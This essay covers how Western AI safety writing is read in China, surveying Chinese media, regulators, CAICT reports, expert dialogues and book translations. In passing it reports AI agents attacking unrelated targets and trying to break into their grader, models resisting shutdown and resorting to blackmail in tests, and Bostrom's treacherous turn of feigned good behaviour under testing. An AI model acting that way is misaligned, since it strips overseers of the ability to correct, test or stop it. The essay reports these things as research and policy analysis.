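# How Western AI safety writing is read and received in China

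## The writers, readers and institutions involved

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI. A day later AI Era, a popular account on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, published a faithful and sympathetic summary, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). In September Amodei published another essay, calling for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. Two days later a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

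"Western AI safety writing" refers here to the essays, books, forecasts and papers, mostly American and British, whose authors believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and propose ways to prevent one. Understanding its reception in China requires knowing its main arguments, who reads it there, and whose responses speak for the state.

Many of the authors come from inside the industry or close to it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for the United States to keep its lead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. It argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *AI 2027* (2025),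 by Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, and several co-authors, narrates a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, surveys risks and defences. All of these writers expect superintelligence within a few years.

Each of these texts combines a claim about AI, which is true or false regardless of country, with a claim that casts China as the rival. A Chinese reader can easily accept the first and resent the second. This only partly explains why the two receptions differed, because the January essay also had plenty about China in it. In that essay Amodei, a prominent supporter of American controls on chip exports, described the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat. The rest of the difference has to do with who replied.

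### The core argument

The claim about machines starts from the speed of AI progress. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that if the current exponential progress continues, "which is not certain", AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. One reason to expect faster progress is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In a line from the same essay excerpted by the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, Amodei wrote that one generation of AI was perhaps one to two years from building the next without human help. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of this feedback loop, and that the loop was starting across the industry.

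Speed would matter less if developers could be sure what goals their systems were pursuing. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is hard because developers do not write a modern model's goals into its code. They train the model by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, but the measure only approximates what they want, so the model may learn to raise its score in ways nobody intended. Checking is also hard, because a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well afterwards.

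Amodei's main example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries about a more capable future swarm with the same faults.

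Competition discourages caution because a company that stops to check its model falls behind one that does not. Amodei warns that commercial incentives encourage a "race to the bottom". Governments face the same pressure. The day after the September essay appeared, President Trump played down calls to slow AI development, ABC News reported. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

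Together, these points imply that people may build systems more capable than themselves, with goals nobody has verified, and release them in a hurry. They could then lose the ability to direct, correct or stop those systems, which is what "loss of control" means.

The "may" in that conclusion matters, because someone could accept the claim about speed and still think alignment will prove manageable, or accept that alignment is hard too and trust governments to restrain the race. Amodei himself calls current models a gold mine of insight into how to build AI well, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. The Western writers disagree mostly about competition. Aschenbrenner wants an American victory, Hendrycks and his co-authors want a standoff, and Amodei wants a slower race in which the United States keeps its lead. Competition is also where the proposed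 remedies fall on China.

In misuse, a person, group or government directs an AI system to do harm and the system complies, whereas loss of control means the system does harm that nobody ordered. Semafor's summary of the January essay lists AI itself seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making bioweapons, of which only the first is loss of control. The two problems need different remedies. Perfect alignment would not stop a malicious owner and would give them a more reliable weapon. Restricting who may use a system does little good if the system itself behaves harmfully.

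Some cases look like both misuse and loss of control. In his September essay, Amodei describes a scenario in which a swarm of agents takes over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage would resemble that of an ordinary cyberattack, but it counts as loss of control if no human wanted it. "Frontier risk", a common label for severe harm from the most capable models, covers both.

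The distinction between loss of control and misuse also matters politically for Chinese readers. The abstract of *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) puts "autonomy risks" under one heading and misuse by large actors, including AI-enabled totalitarianism, under another. The essay discusses the Chinese government under misuse, so an editor in Beijing can report the loss-of-control half at length without discussing the Party.

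### Who reads and who decides in China

Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) warn in *China x AI Reference list* that "China is not a monolith" and advise caution with any source claiming that "China does X". At least seven kinds of actor matter here, and they have different jobs.

The technology press includes AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), which publish through WeChat public accounts, channels that readers subscribe to inside the app. Each has millions of followers, and mainstream sites regularly republish their articles.

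Research laboratories and universities supply most of the experts. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are government-backed and both build and test models. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, under the policy scholar Xue Lan, works on rules and on talks with foreigners. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies comparable to the British and American AI safety institutes, records concern about extreme AI risks among senior people at all three. Several such bodies now belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes.

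AI companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba train the leading Chinese models. They would have to test more or release later if anyone in China decided to act on the Western safety argument.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct power over AI of any official body. It is the main regulator of online content, and Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes it as the lead author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

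TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works under the CAC and writes technical standards, many of them voluntary. In 2024 it issued an AI Safety Governance Framework that lists loss of human control among the risks, and a second version followed in 2025. MIRI, an American institute that warns of extinction from AI, cites a third version in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

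The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, evaluates AI models. Its July 2024 report on its testing platform prominently cited British-Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could take over humanity. One of the platform's tests apparently looks for "appeals for rights" in a model's answers. The platform also checks for violent content and offences against "public order and morality", so although the citation shows that CAICT's researchers know Hinton's argument, it is unclear how much of their work is based on it.

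The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad and represents it in international talks on AI. It has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the CAC or the industry ministry, and it relies on outside AI experts, including Xue's institute.

Experts therefore often lack the authority to make policy. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in Washington as well as Beijing. Sheehan similarly observes that the Chinese experts best placed to talk to Americans often have little real power, while the officials who have it often have little experience of such talks or interest in them. Reading every essay on the list and agreeing with most of them does not give a laboratory director in Shanghai the power to change the rules.

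### Whose words carry weight

A Chinese article's authority depends on who wrote it and whom the writer answers to, and the platform where it appears is a poor guide to this. WeChat carries both AI Era, a commercial publication, and Yuyuan Tantian, an account with ties to the state broadcaster. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) published a critical article about Anthropic in August. *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), roughly "Taking aim at Chinese AI: America's 'tech right' brings out a Cold War script", attacks Amodei's September essay. It ran on the commercial portal Sina, but the text came from Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the capital's Party committee.

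State media answer to the Party or to a government body, and their political commentary shows what line the authorities favour or at least tolerate, though it is not policy. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) describes *Global Times*, which published the best-known editorial against Amodei, as a state-backed tabloid. The tabloid's editors called the essay a "Cold War playbook" on 13 September, the same day that *Beijing Daily* used the Chinese equivalent in a headline. When several state outlets use the same phrase within a day, that probably reveals more about the official mood than any one editorial does.

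The Foreign Ministry's response was milder, but it carries more weight because it commits the government. Asked at a regular press conference, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI. The ministry is the only Chinese government department that holds a press conference every working day, according to the Shanghai news site Shine, so it is often the first official body that reporters can ask about a foreign essay. A prompt reply from a spokesman does not mean that the agencies in charge of AI have studied the text.

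The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned outlet, covered both *AI 2027* and Amodei's January essay, but not every article in a state-owned outlet is a political signal.

Commercial media need readers, and their editors have to stay within the censors' limits. A long, friendly summary on AI Era is good evidence that the topic interests Chinese engineers and investors and that the editors thought it safe to publish, but it is not evidence of official approval. In May 2026, the essays were circulating freely and had not been systematically politicised, and AI Frontiers inferred from this that the state had no coherent narrative of its own about transformative AI. That inference was reasonable then, but the September editorials weaken it, at least for essays whose authors ask Washington to hold China back.

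Individual accounts carry the least authority but can be the most candid. On 13 September, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a personal blog post about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities, and it went viral. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu begins to describe a communist future of abundance but breaks off, worried that the post will not get past the censors. Even a frank post therefore leaves things out, sometimes by the author's own choice. Liu does not speak for DeepSeek, but its engineers' beliefs have some bearing on what the company will do.

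### Exposure, agreement and action

Three claims are easily confused: that Chinese people read Western AI safety writing, that they believe it, and that China is acting on it. Each needs its own evidence.

Exposure means that a person or institution has encountered the argument, perhaps only in an incomplete summary. Agreement means judging the argument, or some step of it, to be true. Action means doing something recommended in the argument, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, delaying its release or writing a rule. Crediting an action to Western AI safety writing also requires showing that the action would not have happened anyway.

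The *Global Times* editorial shows exposure without agreement, since its writers knew Amodei's essay well enough to attack it. AI Frontiers collected 61 Chinese sources on the four essays and found that 85% took no position on the content, which its article presents as "serious, sympathetic engagement". The engagement was certainly serious, but a journalist who reports an argument neutrally has not endorsed it, so the figure measures exposure rather than agreement.

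In his blog post, Liu shares some Western concerns about AI but does not act on them. He fears that a few companies will control the best AI while everyone else has to use weak versions, and he expects AI to match or surpass him at his own specialist work within six months to a year. He continues because other companies' models would advance even if he stopped. This is almost exactly the Western point about competition, and Liu is himself one of the competitors. He agrees only in part, since the passages that Zhang translates are about jobs and concentrated power, and Anthropic is the company he least wants in control of the most advanced AI.

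Chinese regulators can also take steps that resemble what Western safety advocates want without agreeing with them. The CAC requires developers to register their models and test them before release, but Sheehan explains that it built this system chiefly for "content security", to keep AI from upsetting existing controls on online speech. The CAC and the bodies under it have turned to other dangers, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, only in the past two years or so. The system may still prove useful for frontier risk. In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng, speaking for the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, observed that regulators who became worried about biological weapons could add them to the self-assessments that developers already file.

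Statements by China's leaders are harder to interpret. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" (失控) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, but that it is unclear whether he meant alignment. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

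In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the Chinese leadership's attention to AI safety to the progress of China's own models. In Lu's account, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but now that those models are approaching the frontier, the leadership has its own reasons to talk about it. If Lu is right, the subject would have risen on the agenda even if no one in Beijing had read Western essays such as Amodei's.

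## What Chinese experts mean by AI safety

The Chinese word for "safety" in "AI safety" is *anquan* (安全), which also means "security". Food safety, cybersecurity and national security are all *anquan*. English has two words, but people sometimes treat them as interchangeable, so *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) sets out to define each. Roughly, safety means preventing harm from a system's own faults, and security means protecting something from an enemy. Chinese speakers have to add other words to show which one they mean, and often have no reason to.

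Translators into English have to choose between "safety" and "security", and the results are uneven. The English text of TC260's 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework* has "safety" in its title, but its first principle is a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a formula from Chinese diplomacy. Jeffrey Ding, an American academic who translates Chinese writing on AI, avoids the choice by writing "safety/security", as in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines* (Wu, Wang and Shi, 2026) uses "security & safety", which it shortens to "SS". Translating into Chinese can also be a problem. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, its old and new names were identical in Chinese. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), roughly "Research report on AI safety governance",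 published in January 2026, gets round this by leaving the new name in English.

If American and Chinese officials signed a statement promising to work together on AI safety, the Americans might believe that China had agreed to study loss of control. The Chinese officials might have had in mind hacking, leaked data, banned content and dependence on foreign chips, all of which the Chinese term *anquan* covers. Both sides could sign in good faith and not notice the disagreement until someone proposed a specific test.

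Analysts disagree about how closely Chinese and Western views of AI safety align. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes a growing belief among Western researchers that Chinese views are converging with theirs, and argues that the two differ fundamentally. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), is more hopeful. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) points to the Trump administration's June 2026 orders on AI security and to Xi Jinping's call in July for AI that is "secure and controllable". But as Xiao describes them, the American orders deal mostly with hacking, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious actors, so the two governments may be converging mainly on the security sense of *anquan*.

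### "Trustworthy" and "controllable"

*Anquan* often appears alongside *kexin* (可信, "trustworthy") and *kekong* (可控, "controllable"). Much of the Chinese work on trustworthy AI concerns ordinary reliability, such as whether a system's answers are correct and whether anyone can explain them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses "trustworthy" in a more ambitious sense, close to "aligned". Its director, Zhou Bowen, has promoted a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks). According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the lowest rung is training that gets a model's behaviour approximately right. Higher up, people can intervene in the model to correct it, and at the top the model reflects on its own actions and on its understanding of human values.

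"Controllable" is harder to define. According to CAICT, most Chinese banks run the AI models they buy on their own premises to keep them "safe and controllable", which here means protecting the banks' data. The same report has a section on how growing abilities make AI harder to keep safe and controllable, where the phrase refers to the model's own behaviour. The two meanings make sense given who wrote the report. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* lists the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, among its authors' affiliations.

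The term "loss of control" is also vague. In CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, finds no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. Li proposes that an AI system is out of control if it does not operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Li also lists under loss of control the danger that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make weapons, which Western writers would normally call misuse. Experts on both sides recognize the vocabulary problem. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) describes a meeting with the Brookings Institution in Munich at which the two sides proposed 20 risk terms and then exchanged definitions of nine.

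The vocabularies overlap in some cases, such as a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. In China this is a failure of *anquan*, classed as content security. According to ChinAI, when CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 model, they found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk". Li's definition, read literally, would make the chatbot a mild case of loss of control, because it has departed from what its makers intended. An American tester would probably not record a safety failure, although American companies do treat some of their own content rules, such as those on self-harm, as safety rules.

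Chinese and American testers both worry that AI models could help hackers, and they run similar experiments. In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk.

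A model that resists shutdown is the classic Western example of loss of control, and Chinese researchers know the experiments. CAICT cites tests by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down 7 times out of 100 despite instructions to allow it, and another test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail 84% of the time. CAICT's researchers regard resistance to shutdown as a safety problem, but not the central one. They put these findings third in their list of "safe and controllable" problems, after invented facts and the biases that arise when a model combines text with images.

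### Priorities at the 2026 expert meetings

The same difference in emphasis appears at Track 2 dialogues, unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026), a participant in several of these dialogues writes that Chinese policymakers and people from industry concentrated on American chip restrictions, the registration of models with regulators, content rules, copyright in training data, and apps that imitate a human companion. The Americans concentrated on the most capable models, catastrophe, and loss of control over future agents.

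One participant's impressions cannot show how common each view was, but the first official US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went similarly. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation criticised American restrictions. Some Americans involved complained privately that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the two sides never seriously discussed frontier risk.

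Many Chinese experts feel that their country has built a fairly complete system of AI rules while the United States lacks even a basic federal one, and they ask why Washington should lead the conversation about AI safety. Others say that if Americans are truly worried about frontier AI, they should regulate their own companies before lecturing anyone else.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers another explanation in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He says Beijing deals with a new technology in three stages: "control, harness, govern". From 2021 to 2023 it worked on controlling speech, with rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and then generative AI. It then began pushing AI into the rest of the economy, and has only recently turned to wider social effects. Its April 2026 rules on human-like AI, which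 address addiction and harm to minors, belong to this last stage. On this account, companion apps came up at the meetings because Chinese regulators had just been working on them.

The Americans replied that they had not forgotten jobs, privacy or copyright. They said frontier models create new kinds of risk that existing laws do not cover. A model might learn to deceive people or, once connected to tools and the open internet, do things that nobody asked for. They warned that if governments wait for proof of this danger, the proof may be a catastrophe, and that one that began in the United States would soon reach China. They also disputed the claim that the United States has no AI regulation, pointing to California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and to federal consumer-protection and cybersecurity rules that already apply to AI.

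Neither answer fully addresses the other side's complaint. One state's law is not a national system, and a complete register of Chinese models would not show whether any of them deceives its testers. Sheehan says that Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks is "nowhere near the level" of American companies' testing, partly because they already spend so much effort complying with government rules. American companies have had few such rules, so they have put more work into voluntary tests.

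Some of the Americans suggested starting with safety testing, biosecurity assessments and limits on what agents may do. A few wanted both countries to build a kill switch into their most advanced systems. Some Chinese experts feared that joint testing would be used to gather intelligence on Chinese companies, especially if it required access to a model's weights or training data. Promises that did not involve such access would be easier to make but hard to verify.

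### Does China worry less about foreign terrorists?

Americans discussing AI safety quickly bring up terrorists with bioweapons, but Sheehan finds that people in China have long been more sceptical of this danger. In the ChinaTalk conversation, he offered a "half-baked take" on why. He suggested that Americans see their country as the first target of any foreign terrorist group, whereas Chinese officials think of terrorists as domestic and from one particular ethnic group. The officials therefore worry less that a foreign group might use AI against them.

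Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the US National Security Council, called this "a bad take". He said the Party sees itself as profoundly under siege and, under Xi, plans for worst cases more than any other regime he could think of. If it worries little about AI's role in chemical or biological weapons, the more likely reason is that it doubts how much AI adds to what attackers can already do, and those doubts may be fading. Sheehan replied that the Party does feel under siege, but usually by the United States, which is a very different threat from a terrorist group.

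Chinese concern should stay fairly low however good the models get if Sheehan is right, but rise with their abilities if Gewirtz is. Events in 2026 fit Gewirtz's view somewhat better. That spring Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. In April Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of China's best-known computer scientists, joined foreign colleagues in London to discuss AI-driven attacks. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned in a statement that groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. In July the chair's statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. Xiao considers misuse by such groups the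 most promising subject for talks with Washington.

This is far from conclusive. Terrorism is a convenient subject for diplomats because neither government has to accuse the other. The concern also predates Mythos, since the passage on terrorists and weapons in Li's glossary comes from TC260's 2025 framework. Silence about terrorism doesn't reveal much either. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, pointed out that people in China can discuss terrorism on WeChat only in connection with arrests the authorities have already announced.

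### Views of individual researchers

Some of the strongest warnings come from scientists who work closely with foreigners. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, to which about 40 other experts contributed. It says that AI is advancing "at an exponential pace" and that the global system for governing it is fragmenting. According to AI Safety in China, it also warns of a threat to "even human survival" and proposes international emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments and halt model deployment.

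Yao, who won the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. Yao and Zhang both attended the 2024 meeting in Venice, where the participants called for joint action against catastrophic risks. Yao also signed a 2025 statement from Shanghai calling for red lines on AI behaviour. Readers can't tell from these joint statements what worries each signatory most.

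Zhou Bowen, who also leads a new working group on safety standards, talks mainly about balancing safety and capability. Under what Zhou calls the "AI-45° Law", the two should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other is a line at 45 degrees. Zhou has complained that safety research lags behind, and has put money and staff into it. Logogram ranks the Shanghai laboratory among the most active Chinese organisations in safety research, but finds that SafeWork-R1, which the laboratory presents as safe by design, was not obviously trained very differently from other models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which Zhou co-wrote, assesses the "unprecedented risks" of rapidly advancing models.

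Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has thought about superhuman AI since at least 2015, when he wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. Logogram notes that his academy has not produced much safety research. Huang has consistently expected AGI in about 2045, so he can take the danger seriously and see it as far less urgent than Amodei does.

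Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," meaning that engineers cannot reliably predict or direct neural networks. At the time, he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons and worried more about deepfake fraud. Zhang has a commercial interest in the subject, as he is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems.

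Lawyers and security scholars come to the subject in other ways. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences cites leading AI scientists' warnings about superintelligence, and wants the law to let China's cabinet suspend the development of especially dangerous systems. Weng (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, argues for planning against an AI "Chernobyl accident" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (roughly "From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"). Weng starts from "bottom-line thinking", the Party's term for preparing for the worst, and considers harms including energy use and social breakdown as well as accidents. A Chinese scholar can evidently see a need to plan for an AI catastrophe without relying on the Western argument about misaligned superintelligence.

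An essay on the CISS website disputes that the warnings are neutral science. It argues that experts construct stories about risk first and work out the technical threats afterwards, and that whoever gets their definition of risk accepted as "scientific consensus" gains power over how the technology develops. This argument applies equally to Chinese and American definitions, and it does not settle whether any particular risk is real.

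Public statements in China are also hard to interpret, because experts generally avoid contradicting the Party and some may want to look like farsighted members of a global elite. But Logogram doubts that the warnings are a show for foreigners, since most of those it collected were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences. The warnings still come from a few senior people, and other researchers may well think differently. Schneider's impression is that talk of existential risk has spread much less in China than in Berkeley.

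### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

Unlike most of these individuals, CAICT has ranked loss of control against other dangers. Its 58-page report of 24 November 2025, which AI Safety in China summarises, sorts risks by severity, likelihood, and the maturity of the technology involved. Severe and likely risks that current systems already show receive high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries receive medium priority because they are likely and the technology is mature, but the harm is relatively small.

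CAICT's researchers give "medium-low priority" to loss of control over AGI and AI self-awareness. Only lesser matters, such as applications still at the proof-of-concept stage, rank below them. The researchers accept that the harm would be very severe, but they consider it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. They still recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

Whatever the exact weights, a chatbot that leaks customer data ranks above the end of human control over AI. One argument for this ranking is that regulators have limited staff, data leaks are happening now, and it is hard to write rules for a technology that nobody has built. The counterargument, which the Americans made at the expert meetings, is that some disasters leave no chance to correct the rules afterwards. If a harm is irreversible, low maturity may be a reason to start early, while there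 is still time to prepare.

The ranking also depends on a forecast, which CAICT made before Mythos and before the OpenAI agents' attacks that worried Amodei. If its researchers now think loss of control is more likely, their method would rank it higher even if their values haven't changed. Their January 2026 report gives no such ranking. In its closing pages, they place AI that surpasses people, and may even be self-aware, in the distant future, and say it is highly uncertain whether such AI would act in humanity's interests. Yet in the section on shutdown experiments, they write that work on superintelligence is already moving from theory into early practice.

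## What has been translated, and by whom

CAICT's reports show that some Chinese specialists follow American safety experiments closely. Other readers depend more on what has been translated into Chinese. A Western book or essay can reach them in the original English, in a full translation, in a summary, or as a few lines in a Chinese work that cites it.

How much of an argument reaches Chinese readers depends on whether they get it from the original, a translation, a summary or a Chinese author who cites it. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that an AI system with the wrong goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off. It therefore passes their tests and acts on its real goals only once nobody can stop it, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Readers of the English book get the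 whole argument with its qualifications, but they need good English and a copy. A full translation keeps the reasoning, though the translator has to choose Chinese terms and the publisher may cut passages. A summary tends to keep the conclusion that AI might turn on people, but leave out the reason good behaviour in a test proves so little. A Chinese author who cites the book may keep even less of it, but can connect it to Chinese debates and may have more standing with officials than any foreigner.

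### The books

Bostrom's book was the first of the major ones to appear in Chinese. CITIC Press, a large state-owned publisher, released it in 2015. Zhejiang Education Publishing House published *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, in 2018.

CITIC also published *Human Compatible*, by Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Russell argues that machines should be built to remain uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to defer to people and to let themselves be switched off. The Chinese edition, *AI新生* (roughly "AI's new life"), was out by 2021. Two leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Huang Tiejun and then-chairman Zhang Hongjiang, endorsed it. Zhang also discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell in public at one of China's most prestigious AI conferences.

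*The Precipice*, a survey of threats to humanity's survival by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, has been translated into Chinese as *危崖*. Both this translation and Russell's had help from people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often conclude that AI risk is a priority. gpcn, a pseudonymous contributor to the movement's online forum, credits a growing group of people working on China and global problems with supporting both.

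Chinese publishers don't always need such help. They normally buy the rights to a book because they expect it to sell. Yuval Noah Harari was already a bestselling author when CITIC published his *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks up to AI, in the same year as the English edition.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, does not seem to have a mainland Chinese edition. The evidence is weak. It is mainly book listings that show only English editions, and such listings often miss translations. If there is no edition, the reason might be censorship, the market, or the time translation takes.

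There are no public sales or print figures for any of these Chinese editions, so nobody outside the publishers can say even roughly how many copies *AI新生* has sold. Library holdings don't help much. An e-book service for libraries in Hubei province lists one copy of *Human Compatible*, in English, as available to borrow.

### A Chinese paper built on Bostrom's book

The best early evidence that senior Chinese scientists had absorbed these books is a paper from Peking University, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021). Its last two authors, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, both sat on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy. The journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering received the paper on 7 April and put it online on 1 June. *Technical Countermeasures* relies heavily on foreign books, although the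 academy funded it through a project on making new-generation AI secure and *zizhu kekong* (自主可控, "independently controllable"). That phrase usually refers to reducing dependence on foreign technology.

Liu and colleagues, however, start with a debate within China. In 2018 the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua wrote in a professional magazine that mainstream researchers were not aiming at AGI and should not actively pursue it, given the worries about it. Huang replied in the next issue that people could not confine themselves to narrow AI, because the evolution of intelligence was unstoppable. The 2021 paper cites both articles, along with Chinese scientists who thought AGI was decades away, and concludes that AGI research is both promising and dangerous enough to need safeguards.

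The paper identifies three sources of danger. People cannot see why a model reaches its answers, so they cannot be sure it is still pursuing its intended purpose. Algorithms and hardware fail, as when a European rocket was lost because a number had more digits than the hardware could handle. An AGI with a consciousness of its own could outgrow human understanding through recursive self-improvement.

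They then assess the risk in terms of ability, motivation and behaviour. For ability they borrow an image from *Life 3.0*, in which the tasks that people can do form a landscape and computers are a rising sea. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design. For motivation they take the treacherous turn from Bostrom, but they use the term for a situation in which AI has surpassed people and is conscious as they are, and it is hard to judge whether it will go on obeying. Bostrom's argument doesn't require consciousness, only goals and the ability to plan. This passage also omits the pretence of good behaviour, which is central to his argument.

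Its practical consequence does appear under behaviour, where the authors compare people and AGI to an employer and an agent who knows more than the employer. They conclude that watching a system in early tests cannot show whether it will be reliable later. Readers of the Chinese paper therefore learn that testing may fail, but only part of the reason why.

The section on giving AI safe motives follows Bostrom most closely. It covers four methods:

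- People could specify an AI's rules or goals directly. The authors doubt that this would work, because rules need definitions of "harm" and "human" that nobody has, and a system told to keep people smiling could do it by stimulating their facial muscles.
- People could give the system modest ambitions, so that it limits its own activity. Bostrom calls this "domesticity". The Chinese term in the paper, *xunhua* (驯化), means taming or domestication, which sounds more like training an animal than choosing a modest goal.
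- They could start with a system whose motives are already good and make it more intelligent, at the risk that its motives change along the way.
- They could specify a procedure by which the AI works out the right standards for itself, instead of writing the standards down.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep the ones that score well, may be a workable way to load human values into a machine. Bostrom was more pessimistic about this method because such a search can find designs that score well without having the intended values. Liu and colleagues add engineering measures of their own, including explicit limits on each action a system may take and monitoring that interrupts the system when its behaviour departs from its intended values.

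The conclusion is startling for an official engineering journal. The paper argues that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, the default result is certain catastrophe, and that people should therefore design a controlled explosion and set the right conditions in advance.

Their recommendations to policymakers are much milder. They say China lags behind the international frontier in AGI safety research because its universities and companies have concentrated on developing AI and paid little attention to making AGI safe. They recommend technical standards, more international cooperation, and training for more specialists, especially Chinese ones. They also want China to track AGI's development, adjust its response as the risks change, and draw on policy debates in other countries and on work in law and ethics when it discusses its own AGI policy. They do not ask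 for a pause, a licensing system or a new regulator. The requests may be mild because the authors were cautious about what they could ask of the state, or because they thought the danger was a long way off. Huang's forecast of AGI in about 2045 makes the second explanation plausible.

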